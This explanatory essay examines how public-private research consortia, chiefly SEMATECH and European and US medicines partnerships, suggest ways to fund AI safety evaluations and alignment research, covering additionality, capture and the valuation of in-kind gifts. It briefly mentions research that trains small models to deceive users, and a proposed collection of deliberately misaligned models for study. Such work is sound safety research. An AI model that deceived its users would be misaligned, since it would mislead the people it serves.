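# Public-private research consortia and what they teach about funding AI safety work

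## What is a public-private research consortium, and why consider one for AI safety?

A public-private research consortium is a standing body through which a government and several companies jointly pay for and direct research. The companies are usually rivals, and the research is pre-competitive, meaning that they are willing to share the results because none of them expects to sell those results as its own product. Since about 1980, consortia have worked on computer chips, air pollution and new medicines. More recently, researchers and policy institutes have proposed shared bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) mentions a catalogue of fourteen plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The most detailed plan has a budget of €35 billion and a staff of 3,000.

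In a public-private research consortium, companies and public bodies share control. In a government grant programme, officials choose what to fund, and companies can only apply. In a trade association, companies pay and decide without a public body, usually to promote their industry. Unlike a regulator, a consortium can't demand documents, forbid a product or impose a fine. Its members join by choice and can leave, which matters a good deal for AI because the companies own the systems that need studying.

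Consortia vary in how they are run and funded. *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs)* (Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues, 2021), a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, draws on interviews with 54 experts and an examination of eight partnerships. A small leadership group set the direction in some of these partnerships, and members voted on it in others. Public money usually came with an expectation of matching funds, meaning that the government pays in a fixed proportion to what the other partners contribute. Many partnerships also relied on membership fees. Partners could make in-kind contributions (staff time, equipment, data or computing) instead of cash.

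### Why rivals underpay for shared research

Suppose two companies, A and B, could each run a research project that costs $10 million. The company that runs a project gains $7 million from it. Its rival also gains $7 million, because the results spread through publications and staff who change jobs. The rival's gain is called a spillover, which is the benefit of one firm's research to others who did not pay for it.

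If both companies run a project, each spends $10 million and collects $14 million, for a gain of $4 million. But A does better by holding back, whatever B does. If B pays, A gains $4 million by also paying and $7 million by holding back. If B does not pay, A loses $3 million by paying and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so neither project happens, although the two together would have cost $20 million and returned $28 million. Using shared results while leaving others to pay for them is called free-riding, and here the incentive to free-ride is enough to stop the research altogether.

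Suppose the government offers matching funds, paying one dollar for each dollar a company spends. A $10 million project now costs the company $5 million and brings it $7 million, whatever its rival does, so both companies go ahead. The government spends $10 million, and $20 million of research happens that otherwise would not have. Economists use the term "additionality" for research that happens only because of a subsidy.

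If the company would instead gain $12 million from the project, it would have paid the full $10 million without help, so the same match gives it $5 million of public money and adds no research. The two cases look the same to an outside observer because in both, a company contributes, a government matches the contribution, and the project gets done. The amount a consortium spends is therefore poor evidence of what it achieved.

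A binding contract between A and B would also have solved the original problem, without government involvement. The argument for public money is stronger when research mostly benefits outsiders. Suppose a joint project costs $10 million and each company would gain only $3 million from it, while the public would gain $20 million in avoided accidents. The companies would turn it down even acting together, because their combined gain of $6 million is less than the cost. If the government pays half, each company spends $2.5 million to gain $3 million, and the public spends $5 million to gain $20 million.

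Real cases are messier but follow a similar pattern. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that chip makers use throughout production and that an international agreement increasingly restricts. Every chip maker needs a substitute, but none has the resources to develop it alone. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), estimates that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research spending on average. That average covers public research in general, and a particular consortium could do much better or add nothing.

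AI safety research probably includes some projects that developers would fund anyway and some that they wouldn't. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, so developers already have reason to pay for that work, and a subsidy for it would add little. A subsidy would add most for research that benefits people other than the developer's customers, or that is likely to produce findings the developer would rather not have.

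### What the money would buy

Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use, from the reliability of everyday software to the design of governing institutions. The proposals for shared funding mostly concern safety evaluations and alignment research.

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might place a model in a simulated company network and see whether it can break into the other machines, or try many ways of getting it to help with a biological weapon. They have to repeat such tests for each new model, preferably before release. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what they are meant to do. A team might train a small model to deceive its users and then compare methods for catching it. A good result could apply to many later models, though nobody can be sure in advance.

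Both kinds of work need skilled people, who are expensive. Wallsten prices an institute of about fourteen resident scholars at roughly $12 million a year, or a little under $900,000 per scholar including overheads. His institute would study incentives and institutions and would need no access to companies' models. Technical groups have larger budgets. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and encourages its grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder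 Support* (2026). These are budgets for whole organisations, so they give only a rough idea of what one evaluation or one line of alignment research costs.

Access to unreleased models is an in-kind contribution that can come only from a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside group with enough money can hire staff and rent computers, but it needs the developer's permission to test a model before its public release or to examine the model's internal workings.

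### Who pays now

Governments spend modest sums on their AI safety bodies. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to give the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. In the US, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The centre, which has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law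 and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A 2017 study of chip consortia by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, cited by the National Academies, recommended $200 million to $300 million a year for ten years for any major programme. The American centre's budget is a twentieth of the lower figure, though the comparison is loose because chip research needs costly fabrication equipment.

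Philanthropy now pays much more than these two governments do. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors from mid-2026, also lists Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, which plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances, has typically given $30 million to $40 million a year. Adding these figures would overstate the total, because some grants pass through two funders and appear twice. Funding has still grown since 2019, when the effective altruism movement, then a leading source of such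 money, spent about $40 million by one estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

Company spending on AI safety is the main unknown. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the developer OpenAI, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no figure. He leads a programme at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but that sum also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It is also hard to classify because it is charitable money whose value depends on the success of a frontier developer. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK institute (Business Today, 2026).

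On these figures, a shortage of money is not the best reason to build a consortium. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another $100 million might in the short run raise salaries more than research output, and its additionality would be low. Access is a better reason, since developers would be members with obligations rather than companies granting favours. A consortium might also last longer than a body with one backer, because it could survive losing one if the others stayed. Wallsten points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its original AI Safety Institute within eighteen months, and that Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 although the institute still had funding.

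The National Academies find that chip partnerships have a mixed record, and that they often fail when they lack a clear agenda, strong industry participation, protection for intellectual property or steady funding over several years. Strong industry participation is awkward when the industry is also being studied, as it would be in an AI safety consortium.

### Three forms of capture

Capture occurs when an organization meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it funds, studies or oversees. It can happen without anyone falsifying a result, and it can affect one part of a research organization without affecting the others.

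One form of capture is control over which questions researchers ask. A consortium could publish only correct findings and still spend its whole budget on stopping users from tricking chatbots, a problem developers want solved, without ever examining whether a particular model was safe to release. Keeping companies out of the choice of projects would reduce this danger, but Peña and colleagues found that industry members value results less when they have no part in choosing the work. That gives them less reason to keep paying. Wallsten, drawing on older work in political science, adds that outside influence is strongest when a body is founded, because the founders' choices about the board and the mandate last long after they step back.

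Companies can also gain influence over research by choosing who does it. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to the company's models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Even if the company doesn't favour friendly applicants, a researcher who hopes to keep that access may choose a less critical topic without being told to. The usual remedy is to place an intermediary organisation between funders and researchers. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute, which the US government and vehicle makers fund jointly to study air pollution. OpenAI gave a more practical reason for paying through the UK institute's fund, which was that the fund already had a working grant-making process and a large pool of proposals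 that experts had reviewed.

Capture of the publication process comes at the end of a project and can undo good decisions made earlier. The American centre, CAISSI, has stopped making its evaluation reports public, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. It is too early to call this capture by companies, because OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the pressure may be wholly political. But public funding has not been enough to keep the centre publishing its results.

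### The main historical cases

The consortia in the table divided money and control quite differently. The details of the extreme-ultraviolet and Global450 projects come from the National Academies.

| Consortium | Years | Industry | Who paid or contributed | What the partners shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | 1980 to present | Motor vehicles | US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Published studies of air pollution and health |
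| SEMATECH | 1987 to 2015, with federal funding until 1996 | Computer chips | US Defense Department and chip makers | Manufacturing methods and tests of equipment |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography partnership | Three years in the late 1990s | Computer chips | Intel, Motorola, AMD and Micron, with the US Department of Energy and three of its laboratories | A prototype machine for printing finer chip patterns |
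| Innovative Medicines Initiative | 2008 to 2021 | Medicines | European Union in cash, drug companies mostly in kind | Data, samples and research methods |
| Global450 Consortium | 2012 to 2017 | Computer chips | Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM, GlobalFoundries and Nikon, with a New York state college | Tools and processes for larger silicon wafers |
| Accelerating Medicines Partnership | 2014 to present | Medicines | US National Institutes of Health, drug companies and nonprofits | Data on the biology of diseases |

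## Did the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH add research or replace it?

SEMATECH was a response to Japanese competition. By 1988 American companies held 43% of the world chip market and Japanese companies 46%, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a favourable later assessment from a Washington research institute. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants with the same equipment produced two to three times as many wafers (the silicon discs used to make chips) in the same time. Fourteen American chip makers formed the consortium in 1987 and 1988 to improve their manufacturing, and the Defense Department agreed to match their contributions, up to $100 million a year.

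The argument for public money was about spillovers: rivals could copy a better manufacturing method fairly easily, so companies preferred to spend on chip designs that they could protect. Webre (1987) explained this in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Chip makers spent roughly $2 billion a year on research, but only $200 million to $300 million of that went to manufacturing. Their equipment suppliers spent another $500 million. Webre calculated that SEMATECH's planned budget of $250 million would raise spending on manufacturing research by about a third, although companies might pay for some of the increase by doing less design work. Economists later tried to check this forecast.

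### What members paid, and why three of them left

Each member owed 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would therefore have paid 5% of them, and a company with $5 billion only 0.3%. Webre notes that the planners wanted a maximum to limit each company's share of the funding, so that none could dominate.

Small firms objected to the minimum dues. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that executives at companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members for six months to two and a half years at its site in Austin, Texas. The terms were easy for a large company such as Intel, which put in about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million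 through better production. Moore counted the lack of new American members among SEMATECH's disappointments. The number of chip companies grew rapidly during its lifetime, but almost none of the new ones joined.

The members also wanted different things from SEMATECH. In *SEMATECH 1990*, a report for the federal council that reviewed the consortium each year, Mayer (1990) found that the largest companies already had advanced manufacturing processes. They valued SEMATECH mainly as a way to keep American equipment suppliers in business, while smaller members wanted to get the processes from it. Spending shifted towards the large companies' priority, and the share of the budget for outside projects, mostly at suppliers, rose from 20% in 1988 to a planned 53% in 1990.

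LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had drifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving equipment companies cash. The grants were probably a better use of public money than process development, because any chip maker could eventually buy the improved equipment, whether or not it was a member.

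### Two theories of why companies joined

Irwin and Klenow asked what membership did to a company's total research spending, dues included. They started from two possible reasons for joining.

The "commitment" hypothesis is that companies join to bind one another to pay for research with large spillovers, which each would otherwise leave to the others. Total spending should then rise, though by no more than the dues, about $100 million a year across the membership. Members could leave on two years' notice and free-ride, so the hypothesis can explain why any stayed only if the subsidy and early access to new equipment gave them a reason to.

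According to the "sharing" hypothesis, the companies had all been running much the same experiments and could now run them once, together, so their total research spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argue that such sharing doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have every incentive to do so without one. Both hypotheses can be partly true.

Their model of sharing depends on a quantity that they call effective R&D, meaning all the research that adds to a company's knowledge, whoever carries it out:

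effective R&D = own R&D + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues of all members

Here λ is the subsidy rate, which equals 1 when the government matches dues dollar for dollar. The parameter θ measures how useful a dollar of consortium research is to a member, compared with a dollar of its own research. If θ is 0.1, ten dollars of SEMATECH's research can replace one dollar of the member's.

If fourteen equal members each pay 1% of sales, their combined dues equal 14% of one member's sales, and the government's match doubles that to 28%. If each dollar of consortium research replaces 10 cents of a member's own research (θ = 0.1), each member can cut its own research by 2.8% of sales and know as much as before. Including its 1% dues, its total research spending would then fall by 1.8% of sales.

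The next table applies this to a company with $1 billion in sales that spent $100 million on research before joining. The middle column shows the same consortium without the government.

| $ million a year | No consortium | Consortium, no subsidy | Consortium, dollar-for-dollar subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Dues | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Company's total spending | 100 | 96 | 82 |
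| Public money per member | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Effective R&D | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The public's $10 million raises the company's saving from $4 million to $18 million but leaves its effective R&D unchanged. The company does not spend the saving on more research because it had already done all the research it thought worth the cost, and the consortium does not change that judgment. On these assumptions, the subsidy lowers members' research costs without adding to what they know.

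### The estimate of $300 million a year

To see which hypothesis fitted better, Irwin and Klenow collected accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American firms whose main business was chips. This gave them 689 observations, each covering one firm for one year. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members. IBM and Hewlett-Packard, for example, were missing because chips were not their main business.

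After SEMATECH opened, average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among the six members and from 7.4% to 11.3% among the other firms. Some of that difference could have come from young, research-heavy firms entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow compared each firm with its own past and adjusted for its age, its spending in the previous year and the state of the industry. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales.

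The $300 million a year for which the study is known comes from converting this estimate into dollars using 1991 figures. The sampled members spent $2.2 billion on research that year, or 10.6% of their sales. Adding back 1.4 points gives 12%, or about $2.5 billion, a difference of $300 million.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen past and current members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Only five answered. Two said they had been able to spend less. The other three reported "no impact", which means their dues had come out of an unchanged budget, at the expense of other research.

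The $300 million looks high for a consortium of this size. Six companies paying at most $15 million each contributed no more than $90 million, and SEMATECH's entire budget was about $200 million. For those six to save $300 million, every dollar SEMATECH spent would have had to replace 25 to 33 cents of research at each of them, about three times the usefulness assumed in the worked example. A rate that high is possible, but it suggests that the comparison also reflects something else about large chip makers in those years.

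The profit figures raise the same suspicion. If sharing research were SEMATECH's only effect, members' profits should have risen by the amount they saved on research. Irwin and Klenow found that members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, several times the estimated saving. They point out that the dollar fell sharply around the time SEMATECH started, that a trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and that the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Their results for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support either hypothesis.

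Irwin and Klenow acknowledge two further limits of their method. Companies chose whether to join SEMATECH, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that affected their research budgets. The method also measures only how members' spending changed relative to that of outsiders. If SEMATECH had led outsiders to spend more, perhaps to keep up, members would appear to have cut back even if their own spending had not changed.

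### Flamm and Wang's reply

Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, economists at the University of Texas, obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results. In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), they found that the key table had swapped two sets of estimates, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets. One estimate, printed as a drop of 1.04 points, should have been a drop of 0.01. Another, which gave large firms more weight, remained at 1.53. Membership therefore seemed to matter only if large firms such as Intel counted for more than small specialists.

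Most of the comparison firms were also unlike SEMATECH's members. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors at all, ten designed chips without manufacturing them, and eleven made only simple components such as single transistors. Just eleven produced a broad range of chips, including all six SEMATECH members, so the members had only five close peers.

Flamm and Wang's deeper objection is to the assumption that consortium research is a perfect substitute for a company's own. Suppose that two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before they can start a $50 million project of their own, which would earn $100 million. Alone, each would spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and both go ahead. Total research rises from nothing to $160 million, although all they have done is share. (The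 figures are invented, but the structure is Flamm and Wang's.)

A fall in spending does not rule out commitment either. In theory, companies that set research budgets jointly will spend more if spillovers are large and less if they are small. When spillovers are small, much of what one company gains from research comes out of the other's profits, so two companies planning together will do less research.

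If sharing makes research cheaper, the industry becomes more profitable and attracts new firms, whose own research offsets part of the members' cuts. Flamm and Wang also argue that sharing can sometimes justify a subsidy, because even an inventor whom nobody can copy usually can't charge every buyer what the invention is worth to them. Society may then gain more from research than the inventor does, so companies may do too little of it.

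They then reran the estimates on narrower groups of firms and on a sample with 46 more firms and data extending to 1998. The table shows some of the estimated effects of membership on research spending, in percentage points of sales. The standard error, in brackets, measures uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error can't be told apart from zero.

| Firms compared | Every firm counts equally | Large firms count for more |
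|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms, to 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad chip makers only, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad chip makers only, to 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

The estimates in the right-hand column consistently show a cut, while those in the left-hand column vary widely. The cut for 1989 to 1992 was the clearest in Flamm and Wang's other results, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero when they used a method that corrects a known bias in this kind of regression. Flamm had told the National Research Council's symposium that the effect was about zero.

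Flamm and Wang conclude, with stated reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That seems the fairest reading, though the $300 million figure deserves little weight. The evidence that members spent more in total is even weaker. Webre's forecast could still have been right, because it covered only manufacturing research. A company that moved $50 million from chip design research to manufacturing research would have done what the government hoped without changing the research total in its published accounts.

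### Evidence from projects, share prices and the end of the subsidy

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, looked at SEMATECH's projects instead of its members' budgets. They calculated the return that members earned on a sample of completed projects and concluded that SEMATECH had advanced important technologies that would not have made economic sense outside a collaboration. This is evidence that particular projects added research. But they did not measure what happened to members' own research, so a company could have gained a joint project and dropped one of its own.

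SEMATECH's choice of projects gives some reason to doubt that it added research. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to work expected to produce usable results within one to three years. Companies are usually more willing to fund such research themselves than work that may take a decade.

A study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, followed share prices after SEMATECH made technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that made chips and also built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but barely moved for specialised chip makers such as Intel. Some companies outside the consortium also seemed to gain, which is consistent with spillovers. The members that investors thought had gained most were therefore missing from Irwin and Klenow's sample.

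The end of federal funding was a more direct test. The federal government planned to fund SEMATECH for five years but extended the funding, spending about $850 million in all. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, which ended in 1996. The remaining members kept paying and, according to Flamm and Wang, paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain finding about SEMATECH, since it shows that many members thought the results were worth the full price. By contrast, Adams and Link found that joint research ventures supported by the US Advanced Technology Program brought in far less revenue than they cost.

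The subsidy to SEMATECH may have added a good deal of research in 1988 but very little by 1995. Webre recounts that an earlier industry attempt to cooperate, Operation Leapfrog, had some of the same goals but fell apart during the chip boom of 1983 and 1984. Clark McFadden, who introduced the session at the National Research Council's symposium, thought that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they had to join. By 1997, however, members valued the research enough to fund it alone, so they might have done so in 1995 as well.

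SEMATECH lasted almost two more decades. It had once turned away the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, but it began working with foreign chip makers in the mid-1990s and renamed itself International SEMATECH in 1999. At the start of the 2000s it had eight American members and five foreign ones. Intel, Samsung and TSMC left in 2015, and SEMATECH became part of a New York state college that May, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* (2015).

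Accounts of why SEMATECH declined differ. CSIS blames the loss of federal money, after which SEMATECH shrank and could not invest enough. It contrasts SEMATECH with IMEC, a Belgian centre that still gets a quarter of its much larger budget from public funds. A former member told Semiconductor Engineering nearly the opposite, that SEMATECH fell apart after it moved to a public-private funding model under New York state, which reduced the companies' authority. An industry analyst offered the simpler explanation that mergers had left fewer companies to share the cost. All three could be true, but none bears much on whether the federal money of the 1980s added research.

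### If developers cut their own safety budgets

In its 1992 report *Federal Research*, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, praised SEMATECH but was unsure whether anyone could repeat its success. Repeating it would be hard in AI safety, because a fall in members' own spending could mean something worse there than it did for chips.

When a chip maker cut its own research and learned just as much from the consortium, the industry became more efficient. Sharing could make some AI safety work more efficient too. If five frontier developers each spend $10 million building nearly identical tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, one shared set would save $40 million. But duplication is worth more in safety testing than in chip making, because a second team that builds its own test may catch a danger the first missed.

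Public money for a consortium can also, in effect, subsidise a developer's other work. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and joins a consortium on the terms in the first table above. It pays $10 million in dues, the government adds $10 million, and the developer cuts its own safety work by $28 million. It now has $18 million more to spend on anything, including making its models more capable. The public has paid $10 million and has no more effective safety research than before.

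A better outcome is possible, as Flamm and Wang's example of shared preliminary research suggests. A consortium might build something that no developer would pay for alone, such as a large collection of deliberately misaligned models for researchers to practise on. Each developer might then find it worthwhile to run studies it would otherwise have skipped, and safety spending would rise. Nobody can predict which effect would be larger, and nobody could measure it afterwards without knowing what developers spend now.

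SEMATECH's history suggests that the most important record for a consortium would be each developer's safety spending for several years before the subsidy was announced. This baseline should list staff, computing and outside grants separately, and the developer should keep the same definitions afterwards. A single total would hide a move from one kind of safety work to another, as chip makers' accounts hid any move from design to manufacturing. Both SEMATECH studies measured spending as a share of sales, which would also mislead for a fast-growing company. If a developer's revenue doubles while its safety budget grows by half, the ratio falls even though the developer is spending more on safety.

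Flamm asked the symposium how chip makers had recorded their SEMATECH dues, because the answer could change his conclusion about whether research spending rose or fell. If the six sampled companies had left their dues out of research spending, up to $90 million of the estimated $300 million cut would have come from bookkeeping rather than a real reduction. An AI developer could create the opposite error by counting its dues as safety spending while cutting the same amount from its own teams, which would leave its reported total unchanged.

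Even with good accounts, a statistical comparison like Irwin and Klenow's would probably fail for frontier AI developers. Irwin and Klenow had 65 non-members to compare with six members, and their result still depended on how much weight the large firms received. There are far fewer frontier developers, and most of them might join. Records of individual projects would be more informative. Before each funding round, developers could tell an auditor in confidence which proposed projects they would pay for anyway. The auditor could then track the proposals that the consortium rejected. If developers paid for most of those themselves, they would probably have paid for many of the funded ones too.

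## How have other partnerships split the bill, and should gifts in kind count?

SEMATECH set its members' dues in dollars, and the government matched them in dollars. Partnerships in medicine have let companies contribute largely in kind, with scientists' time, samples and equipment. Somebody then has to value those contributions before anyone can tell whether each side contributed half. AI companies mostly offer computing and access to their models, which are even harder to value.

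### How Europe matched cash with staff time

The Innovative Medicines Initiative was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the federation of Europe's drug companies. The law behind its second phase, which began in 2014, capped the EU's cash at €1.638 billion and required at least as much from the industry. Companies formed project teams with universities, small firms and other groups. The EU's cash went to these other participants, not to EFPIA's member companies, which did their part of the research at their own expense. That expense counted as their contribution.

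To claim a contribution, a company added up the cost of its share of a project and subtracted any EU money it had received towards that cost. Under the Innovative Health Initiative's *Terms of Reference for the Certification*, independent auditors certify the result. The partnership enters a contribution in its accounts only after validating it.

Suppose the EU gives a university the €10 million it needs to look for early signs of a disease, and three companies together spend €10 million on scientists and laboratory work for the same project. The partnership records an equal split, even though the companies give the university no money. Read literally, the rule would let a company claim the cost of preparing old patient data for the project, but not what it had spent years earlier on collecting the data or the price it could have charged for them.

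Valuing contributions at cost makes them hard to inflate, but the companies' €10 million counts in full even if they would have done the research anyway.

The successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, began in 2021 with a target of €1.2 billion from each side and brought in trade associations for medical technology and biotechnology. Its companies may count a second kind of contribution, called additional activities, which serve the partnership's general aims but fall outside its own budget and calls for proposals. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) warns that these activities may contribute less to a partnership's objectives, because many of them do not go through the same competitive evaluation. The Court, the EU's external auditor, does not audit them.

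Europe's hydrogen partnership, which the Court also reviews, shows how much companies can count under this category. For the 2014–2020 programme, its companies had to provide at least €285 million in additional activities, and they reported €1,039 million. They contributed less than €150 million to the partnership's own projects. The companies may well have spent the money usefully, but one that was already building hydrogen equipment could presumably have reported much of that work without doing anything new.

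The supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, had the opposite trouble. Its private members contributed about €20 million towards a minimum target of €420 million. According to the Court, they could get credit for in-kind contributions only through innovation grants, which made up around 30% of the partnership's grant activities. The EU then raised the target to €900 million without solving the problem, and by the end of 2024 the members had reached 0.3% of the new target.

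An AI safety consortium would probably face the same difficulty as EuroHPC. Under the European method, companies contribute in kind by doing some of the research themselves. If a consortium kept developers out of the research to protect its independence, they would have little to count as a contribution, so it would need cash from them.

### What the auditors and evaluators found

The drug companies contributed most of what they had promised. By the end of 2024, the second phase of the medicines initiative had used €1,212 million of EU cash. The partnership had validated €1,283 million of contributions from companies and other private partners, who had reported another €146 million. Together, these sums came to 81% of the target. The European Court of Auditors attributes the shortfall to the length of the projects.

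The newer health initiative, which was at an earlier stage, had validated €156 million of EU cash and only €11 million of company contributions, with another €52 million reported. Some lag is expected, because companies get credit only after they do the work and have their costs checked. But the lag leaves the public with most of the early risk, since it would have paid far more than half the bill if such a partnership collapsed in its first years.

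The Court approved the accounts of all the EU's joint undertakings, the legal form that these partnerships take. It also found recurring errors in claims for staff costs, where some participants had calculated hourly rates wrongly and others had included overheads in them. These were claims for public cash, but a company that contributes its scientists' time has to calculate the value of that time in the same way.

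The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), written by the consultancy Prognos, judged the medicines initiative a success on most of its own measures. It reports that the second phase exceeded many of its targets and that administration cost 4.5% of the Commission's contribution. It puts "direct leverage" at 1.035, or slightly more than one euro of private contributions for each public euro. The evaluation adds that this ratio mainly confirms that the companies followed the rules, which required equal contributions.

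The evaluation was poorly placed to determine whether the companies would have done the research anyway. The evaluators studied documents and project data and interviewed 20 people, all of whom ran, represented or took part in the programme. They did not compare members' research budgets with those of other drug companies, as Irwin and Klenow had done for chip makers.

*More private than public* (2020), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, was much more hostile. It listed "a litany of problems with industry in-kind funding" and argued that large drug companies dominated the choice of research topics. The two complaints are connected, because a company that contributes its own scientists needs projects they can work on and so has a practical reason to help choose the topics.

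### Cash and kind in separate columns

The Accelerating Medicines Partnership began in the United States in 2014, with ten drug companies, several nonprofits, the medicines regulator and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The partners managed it through the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that supports the agency. Companies still took part in decisions, through representatives on the executive committee and on the steering committee for each disease.

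NIH published the partners' five-year commitments, listing cash and in-kind contributions separately. The table gives them in millions of dollars. The last two columns show the companies' share of the total, which includes small sums from nonprofits.

| Disease area | NIH | Companies, cash | Companies, in kind | Companies' share of cash | Companies' share with in-kind included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
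| Alzheimer's disease | 69.6 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 24% | 47% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 31.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 41% | 47% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis and lupus | 20.9 | 20.7 | none | 49% | 49% |
| All three | 121.5 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 34% | 47% |

The companies contributed almost half of the total in every area if in-kind contributions count, but without those contributions, NIH paid more than three times as much as the companies for Alzheimer's research. News coverage at the launch gave only the totals that included in-kind contributions. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, reported $67.6 million from NIH for Alzheimer's disease and $61.9 million from industry. The industry figure matches NIH's table only if it includes the $40 million in kind.

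As the partnership grew, its headline figure became less informative. In a presentation for the foundation, Gerberding (2024) gave a total of $834 million across ten projects, and NIH gave a similar sum on a later page. Both totals combine money with in-kind contributions, so they don't show how much each partner paid.

### What a dollar of computing credit is worth

AI companies have begun to make gifts of this kind on a much larger scale. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme launched in November 2025, funds the use of AI to speed up scientific research, not research on AI safety. Its consortium of companies and research organisations dates from February 2026. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International, runs the consortium for the Department of Energy. In July 2026 the department announced that members had committed a combined total of more than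 $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and direct funding.

A larger set of pledges followed in October, when eleven partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google each pledged $150 million, according to *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

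These figures are a poor guide to annual spending or to what the gifts cost the companies. Nvidia will spread its $1 billion over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). IBM will contribute "up to" $50 million of access to quantum computers, also over five years, according to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. If a researcher needs only $10 million of access, the other $40 million will go unused.

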